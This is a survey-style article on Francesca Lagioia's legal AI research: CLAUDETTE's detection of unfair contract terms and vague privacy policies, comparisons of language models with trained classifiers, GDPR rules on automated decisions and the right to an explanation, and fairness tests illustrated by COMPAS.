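Relying on stock phrases is also a weakness. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues showing that classifiers of this kind are highly sensitive to small changes in wording. A company could presumably avoid a flag by rewriting the clause while keeping its effect.

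### A flag is not a ruling

Lippi and colleagues' system reports clauses as "potentially unfair" because only a court or another competent body can settle whether a term is unfair. They add that fairness can depend on circumstances outside the text. For example, a right for either side to end the contract may be harmless in one service but unfair in another, where the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address. A senior lawyer should therefore assess whatever the program finds.

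This answer works well for an agency with a senior lawyer, but a consumer who pastes a contract into CLAUDETTE's website sees the flag and the category and has nobody to carry out the next step. The flag also combines two different grades. In the English contracts that Galassi and colleagues used, experts assigned grade 2 to 1,252 passages and grade 3 to only 256, so most flags mark clauses that a lawyer would still have to argue are unfair.

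The program also makes little legal judgment itself. Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, used a later collection of 142 contracts and nine categories of clause. In five of the nine, including termination and unilateral change, the experts had marked every clause as unfair. A program can label those clauses correctly just by recognising what they are about, because the lawyers had already made the legal judgment when they wrote the labelling rules.

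### Giving reasons

Flagging a clause as unfair is more useful when the system also explains why. In *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019) linked unfair clauses to a list of legal rationales, which are short statements of why a clause of that type is suspect, for example that the provider caps compensation at a fixed amount.

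In *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks*, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2022) used memory networks, which are neural networks that can consult a store of texts. The network compares a new sentence with the stored rationales, gives more weight to those that seem relevant and uses them in its prediction. The user can see which rationales carried the most weight. The researchers found that the rationales improved the classification as well as explaining it.

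Because lawyers wrote the rationales, the program cannot invent a legal ground. It can still pick the wrong one.

Lagioia and colleagues used the same list to compare markets in the 2022 survey. They sorted 100 contracts into nine sectors and recorded which practices each clause contained. Of 21,063 sentences, 2,346 were potentially or clearly unfair, and 98 of the 100 contracts limited the provider's liability in a suspect way.

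The most common type of liability clause was a general exclusion, which made up about 20% of the 1,595 instances. Exclusions for gross negligence, which are clearly unfair, made up 0.2%. Companies seem to avoid the wording that courts are most certain to reject. Every contract for productivity software disclaimed responsibility for lost data, compared with 7% of travel contracts. This disclaimer is awkward for file storage services, because customers use them to keep data safe.

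The authors present the survey as support for using AI to study markets. But the figures come from experts' labels, so they provide evidence about the contracts but little about how well a program would have done the survey. The sample consists of prominent services, and smaller companies may write their terms differently.

### Privacy policies

Around the time the GDPR began to apply, the team noticed a new kind of clause that made the privacy policy part of the terms of service. A customer who accepted the terms, sometimes just by using the site, appeared to accept the data processing too. Such clauses became CLAUDETTE's ninth category.

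Privacy policies were harder to check. The team assessed whether each policy contained all the information the GDPR requires, described lawful processing, and used clear language. In a first set of 14 policies, 11% of the 3,658 sentences contained unclear language and 33.9% contained potentially unlawful clauses, according to the 2020 seminar slides. Liepiņa, Contissa and colleagues (2019) then analysed 32 policies in *GDPR Privacy Policies in CLAUDETTE* and named omission as one of the main difficulties.

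An unfair clause appears in the text, where a program can find it. An omission is harder to detect because no single sentence reveals it. If a policy doesn't state how long the company keeps its data, detecting the gap requires knowing what the policy should include and checking the whole document for it. Vague wording is difficult because whether a phrase is clear enough can depend on the text around it. For example, "We collect contact details" tells the reader little unless the next line lists them.

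More recent work focuses on one part of this problem, the categories of personal data that a company says it processes. Grundler, Liepina and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Vague Clauses in Privacy Policies*, built a collection of 30 English policies and marked each relevant clause as fully or insufficiently informative. Grundler, Musicco and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Vague Clauses in Italian Privacy Policies*, did the same for Italian. They compared trained classifiers with large language models on six tasks and tested whether English examples could help with Italian policies, and vice versa.

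Pałka, Lippi, Lagioia and others took a different approach in *No More Trade-Offs* (2024). Privacy policies have had to be either complete or readable, and many are neither. The researchers wrote fuller policies and asked ChatGPT questions about them. It answered fairly well, and they concluded that the law should require complete policies, even if longer, since people could question a chatbot instead of reading them. That would deal with omissions at the source, but users would depend on the chatbot's answers being right.

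### Four languages

Agencies and consumers across the EU work in their own languages, but most of the labelled contracts are in English. Galassi and colleagues asked whether lawyers must label a new collection for every language. They compared four strategies using the terms of 50 services, each available in English, Italian, German and Polish (200 documents). The figures are F1 scores, and the translations come from Google Translate.

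| Strategy | German | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label contracts in the new language | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| A program copies labels over from the English version | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Translate the labelled English contracts and train on them | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Translate the new contract and use the English detector | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Translating the new contract into English, the strategy that required the least work, did at least as well as fresh labelling, which required the most. With Google Translate, its lead over fresh labelling was statistically significant only for German, so the safer conclusion is that translation does no harm. The translation does have to be good, because the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.54 with Apache Joshua, an older translation system.

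All these scores are well below the 0.806 of the earlier study, but the contracts were different, and the authors chose a simple classifier to compare strategies. In the best German result, the classifier still missed about three in ten unfair sentences, and a third of its flags were wrong. Some false alarms came from clauses that let users delete their own content "at any time", a phrase that is suspicious only when the right belongs to the company.

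Language versions can also differ in substance. Spotify's English terms, unlike the German ones, made the privacy policy part of the agreement. Someone who checked only the English version would have warned German customers about a clause that was not in their contract.

### Large language models against trained classifiers

Large language models can follow written instructions, so lawyers might not need to label contract sentences at all. Panarelli and colleagues tested this on the 142 contracts, which contain 37,895 sentences. They used 85 contracts for training, 35 for tuning and 22 for the final test. The team trained a support vector machine of the original kind and seven smaller language models related to BERT on the labelled sentences. They compared these with seven large language models, which received only the definitions of the categories and, in some versions, eight examples of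 each.

Prompting usually worked best when the model was asked first whether a sentence concerned a given category, and then whether it was unfair. The table shows each large model's best result by macro-F1, which counts every category equally. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so the many fair sentences dominate it.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom LegalBERT (trained) | 0.96 | 0.78 |
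| Support vector machine (trained) | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo-12B | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Phi3-14B | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Codestral-22B | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Law-Chat-7B | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.29 |

LegalBERT performed best, but Qwen came fairly close without any training on the task and was slightly better at spotting clauses that bring in the privacy policy. The smaller models often flagged sentences that merely described a procedure, such as how to start arbitration. The paper, whose first author was a student at Bologna, won Panarelli and colleagues an award for the best innovative application at the 2025 ICAIL conference.

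The trained classifiers were also about a thousand times faster, taking one or two milliseconds per clause while the large models took at least a second. An average contract in the collection has about 270 sentences, so a large model would need about four and a half minutes to check it, which a consumer with one contract could wait. An agency checking 10,000 contracts on the same equipment would need a month with a large model, compared with an hour or two with a trained classifier.

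The ranking is probably out of date. All seven large models were small enough to run, when compressed, on two ordinary graphics cards, and far stronger models now exist. *Text to Trust* (2025), by a different group, extended the comparison on CLAUDETTE's data to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, but newer models have overtaken those too. Panarelli and colleagues expected larger models to do better and planned to train some on their data. The speed advantage may last longer, since an agency will still need little computing power to run a small classifier on every contract it can collect.

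## Automated decisions, data protection and fairness

Lagioia has studied when EU law allows automated decisions, what companies must explain about them, and how to tell whether they treat groups of people fairly. A bank's program, for example, can refuse thousands of loans in an hour and send each applicant only a form letter.

### CompuLaw

Much of this research took place within CompuLaw. Sartor argued that computer systems are now too numerous and too fast for people to watch, so officials cannot catch every illegal act from outside. He concluded that the systems should contain the law themselves. According to *Legal protection in the era of infosphere*, a summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, the project aimed to partly translate legal and ethical requirements into a form that computers can reason with. For example, an online shop's pricing program could check every price against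 a built-in rule that forbids charging people more because of their ethnic origin.

A ban on lending to children is easy to program, but a ban on contract terms that cause a "significant imbalance" is much harder. This is one reason CLAUDETTE learns from lawyers' examples.

CompuLaw ran from 1 November 2019 to 31 October 2024. The European Research Council contributed €1,274,200 to the EUI and €999,350 to Bologna, according to the site Opendata, web and dolomites, which republishes EU grant data. The kick-off slides by Sartor (2020), *Overview*, list law, economics and the theory of regulation as the areas the EUI covered.

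Lagioia worked on CompuLaw from the start, first as a senior research fellow at the EUI and later from Bologna. The project's publication list on CORDIS has more than two dozen works with her name, including the article on Dr Watson and several CLAUDETTE papers, so the project supported her work on liability and contracts as well as automated decisions.

CORDIS's *Computable Law*, the project's official report on work up to April 2024, describes a prototype system for legal argument and further development of CLAUDETTE. Programs that would comply with the law on their own, in self-driving cars and consumer markets, were still only planned at that point, six months before the grant ended.

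Lagioia also worked on ADELE, a European project that began in 2021, and on LAILA, its Italian counterpart from 2020. According to Lagioia, both aimed to build machine-learning tools that predict court decisions in civil, commercial and tax cases.

### Can AI comply with the GDPR?

In 2020 the European Parliament's panel on science and technology published *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study Lagioia wrote with Sartor, under his supervision. It examined the GDPR, which never mentions AI but restricts much of what AI developers do with personal data.

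One restriction is purpose limitation, which requires a company to collect data for a stated purpose and not use it later in a way incompatible with that purpose. Suppose a shop records purchases to deliver them. Three years later, it wants to use those records for a purpose nobody had in mind when it collected them, training a program to predict which customers will pay late.

Data minimisation is the rule that a company should hold only the data it needs. Machine learning tends to work better with more data, and developers often cannot tell in advance which details will be useful.

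Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

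Sartor and Lagioia think AI can comply with all three rules if regulators interpret them flexibly. Their main step is to separate training a model from applying it to a person. When the shop trains its program, it learns general patterns, such as a link between late payment and frequent returns. The GDPR treats reuse for statistics as compatible with the original purpose, so this training would usually be lawful with proper safeguards. When the shop predicts that a particular customer will pay late, it creates new personal data about her, and the GDPR applies in full to that prediction.

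They treat minimisation similarly. A company can sometimes comply by making data harder to connect to individuals, for instance by replacing names with codes, instead of collecting less. Anyone who reconnects the data to a person would be creating new personal data and would need a legal basis for it.

The distinction between training a model and applying it to people is useful, but companies usually train models in order to apply them. It is also unclear which models deserve the flexible treatment. Sartor and Lagioia would allow training when the resulting system is "socially beneficial" and respects data protection rights, but a lender will probably regard its own credit model as beneficial.

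They concluded that the GDPR needed no major changes but that companies needed far more guidance. The European Parliamentary Research Service's options brief (2020), which shares the study's title, describes two risks of leaving the rules vague. Large companies may exploit the uncertainty, while small ones may give up lawful projects for fear of heavy fines. The study's recommendations included:

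- specific guidance from data protection authorities, with realistic examples
- a duty on companies to make reasonable and reliable assessments of people
- easy ways to opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour
- collective legal action, so that people need not sue one by one
- a public debate about which uses of AI to ban outright

In a 2021 study for the Parliament, *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services*, Sartor, Lagioia and Federico Galli returned to the subject of consent. Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific and informed, but someone who wants to read a news article will often click "accept" without learning which companies will receive their data. The study considers both how to improve consent and how to limit what companies may do once they have it. Such limits protect people who never read the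 notice. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 set them for some advertising. Online platforms may not target adverts by profiling children or by using sensitive data such as health or religion, even with consent.

### The right to an explanation

In 2020, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled people to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 in the law's preamble does, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves. Article 15 grants access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean just a general description of the system.

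Sartor and Lagioia called the position uncertain and proposed a compromise in which companies would explain individual decisions as far as the technology allows and at reasonable cost. The explanation could be fairly general, provided the person could use it to contest the outcome. The options brief calls this a "best-effort" obligation and proposes balancing it against the need to use the most effective technology.

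The EU Court of Justice has since ruled twice on credit scores. The first case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA and, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), was the first in which the Court interpreted Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

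In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen.

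The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it reached its result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because the person must be able to understand the explanation. It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. A company that relies on trade secrecy must show the disputed information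 to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The rulings support Sartor and Lagioia's view that an explanation can leave out technical detail but must help the person contest the decision. They also support the claim that the GDPR needed no major change, since the Court found a right to an explanation in the existing text. But this right is stronger than the one the study proposed. The Court said that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, so a lender that chooses a model it cannot explain has a legal problem even if it has tried hard to explain it.

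The right covers only decisions that count as solely automated, which still leaves a large gap. If a bank employee seriously considers the score along with other evidence, neither ruling clearly helps the applicant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills the gap by granting an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI. The University of Bologna's *Sartor, Giovanni* page lists a 2024 commentary on that article by Lagioia and Sartor.

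In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change, which usually takes well over a year, so the wording has probably not changed as of late 2026.

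### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness tests

An applicant may understand an automated decision and still suspect that the system is harder on people like her. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, which judges consult on matters such as probation. *Algorithmic fairness through group parities* (Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor 2022, in print 2023) uses the dispute to examine what statistical tests of fairness can show. Riccardo Rovatti is a professor of electrical and information engineering at Bologna.

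In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly labelled 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

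Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Among the defendants COMPAS predicted would reoffend, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did. Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different group parities, which are tests that require some statistic of a system's predictions to be equal across groups.

To show how this can happen, Lagioia and colleagues invented a much simpler program called SAPMOC (COMPAS spelled backwards). It considers only whether a defendant has a criminal record, and flags everyone who has one as a future reoffender. Their imaginary population contains 1,500 Blues, of whom 1,000 have a record, and 1,500 Greens, of whom 500 do. In both groups, 80% of people with a record reoffend, and 20% of people without one do.

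| Result | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 100 | 200 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 400 | 800 |

SAPMOC applies the same rule to everyone and is right 80% of the time in both groups. It still fails most of the tests.

| Parity | Statistic that must be equal | Blue | Green | Passed? |
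|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that it flags | 67% | 33% | No |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of non-reoffenders that it wrongly flags | 33% | 11% | No |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of reoffenders that it misses | 11% | 33% | No |
| Treatment equality | Wrongly flagged people per missed reoffender | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Calibration | Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% | Yes |

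A Blue who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged as a Green who would not reoffend, which was essentially ProPublica's complaint. A flag means the same thing for both groups, which was Northpointe's defence.

The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, the shares of each group that reoffend. The rate is 60% for Blues (900 of 1,500) and 40% for Greens (600 of 1,500). Suppose a better program caught 80% of reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags were still correct. It would catch 720 Blues and 480 Greens, but it would also flag 180 innocent Blues and 120 innocent Greens. That is 30% of the 600 innocent Blues and 13% of the 900 innocent Greens. As long as the base rates differ and the program makes mistakes, it cannot have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates across the two groups. *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification* (2024)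 cites several impossibility theorems of this kind.

Lagioia and colleagues go further and claim that any system satisfying two independent parities must have the same statistics in both groups, apart from group size. SAPMOC itself is a counterexample. Its flags are equally reliable for both groups, and so are its decisions not to flag, yet the groups have different base rates. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates doesn't depend on their claim.

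SAPMOC could achieve statistical parity by ignoring the records of 500 Blues, so that it flagged a third of each group. This would spare 100 Blues who would not reoffend but miss another 400 who would, and accuracy for Blues would fall from 80% to 60%. SAPMOC could also treat a Blue and a Green with identical records differently.

### Who should set the threshold

Lagioia and colleagues divide an automated decision into three steps. The system gives a person a score, a threshold turns the score into a label such as "high risk", and someone acts on the label. The score should be as accurate as possible, while the threshold is a choice about which mistakes matter more. A hospital might test every patient with more than a 20% chance of a disease, because missing a case is dangerous. A bank might block a card only when fraud is 85% likely, because blocking an honest customer is bad for business.

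A second version of SAPMOC uses a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5 it makes the same errors as the first version. Raising the threshold to 0.77 for Blues alone would cut their false positive rate from 33% to 11%, the same as for Greens. But the program would then miss 48% of Blue reoffenders, up from 11%.

The authors accept different thresholds for some purposes. A university might use them as affirmative action, to admit more students from an underrepresented group. Different thresholds would be a bad idea in a program that predicts diabetes if the disease is more common in one group, because equal numbers of positive results would mean missing sick people in that group or testing healthy people in the other.

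They also find different thresholds for different groups hard to justify in criminal justice, where they consider calibration the key test. If too many harmless people stay in prison, they suggest raising the threshold for everyone, which would most help the group with more flagged members. Alternatively, courts could respond to a high score with supervision and support instead of longer detention. They conclude that group parities are at most clues to injustice, and that whether to enforce one is a political choice that accountable people should make.

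This is a sensible division of labour, and it directs attention to what happens to people after the score. The main objection is that the courts' data cover only the reoffenders whom the police catch. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Blues and 400 of 1,000 Greens reoffend, but the police catch 300 of the Blues and 200 of the Greens because they patrol Blue areas more heavily. A program that matched the records perfectly would rate Blues as 50% riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It would still pass the calibration test because the test uses the same records.

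A paper on the University of Windsor's website argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome someone chose to measure. Correcting for fairness may therefore make a system more accurate about what matters. Lagioia and her colleagues acknowledge uneven policing and suggest that different thresholds could correct for it. But to set those thresholds correctly, a court would need to know how many offences the police had missed in each group, which arrest records do not show. This weakens the case for relying on calibration in criminal justice, where Lagioia and her colleagues rely on it most.

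There is also a philosophical objection. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that fairness does not require calibration, since we don't usually think ordinary hiring is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration.

### EQUAL

Lagioia has continued this research as principal investigator of EQUAL, which involves the universities of Bologna, Palermo and Turin. According to the University of Bologna's *People* page, the Bologna team includes Sartor, Rovatti and Rūta Liepiņa, who also worked on CLAUDETTE. Elena Consiglio is in the Palermo team, and Ugo Pagallo, a law professor, is in the Turin team.

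The project combines legal research on discrimination with experiments on predictive programs and language models. At its final conference in Bologna on 23 January 2026, Rovatti spoke about the trade-off between group fairness and performance, the subject of the COMPAS article. Lorenzo Acconciamessa, from Palermo, discussed the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights.

Two other talks in the University of Bologna's programme dealt with asylum. Matteo Rossi Reich presented a case study that extracted features from asylum requests and predicted their outcomes to evaluate fairness, and Andrea Galassi and Paolo Torroni asked whether language models can assess applications. Group parities are hard to apply to asylum. People from different countries face different dangers, so equal acceptance rates across nationalities would be poor evidence of fairness. The correct decision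 is also harder to establish than in the COMPAS case, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an applicant who was sent home had stayed, or if one who stayed had been sent home.

EQUAL's researchers also developed a way of testing language models on legal questions. Sinan Gültekin, Rossi Reich, Francesca Galloni, Lagioia and three colleagues presented it in *A Two-Dimensional Evaluation Framework* at the 2025 JURIX conference. The framework assesses the facts in an answer separately from the reasoning. A model might correctly say that a lender must explain a refusal but cite the GDPR's article on erasing data, or it might reason flawlessly from a repealed law. A single mark for the final answer would miss the first mistake and would not show what caused the second.

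Gültekin and Galloni presented the framework again at the final conference. Lagioia chaired the closing discussion, "Can fairness be automated?"
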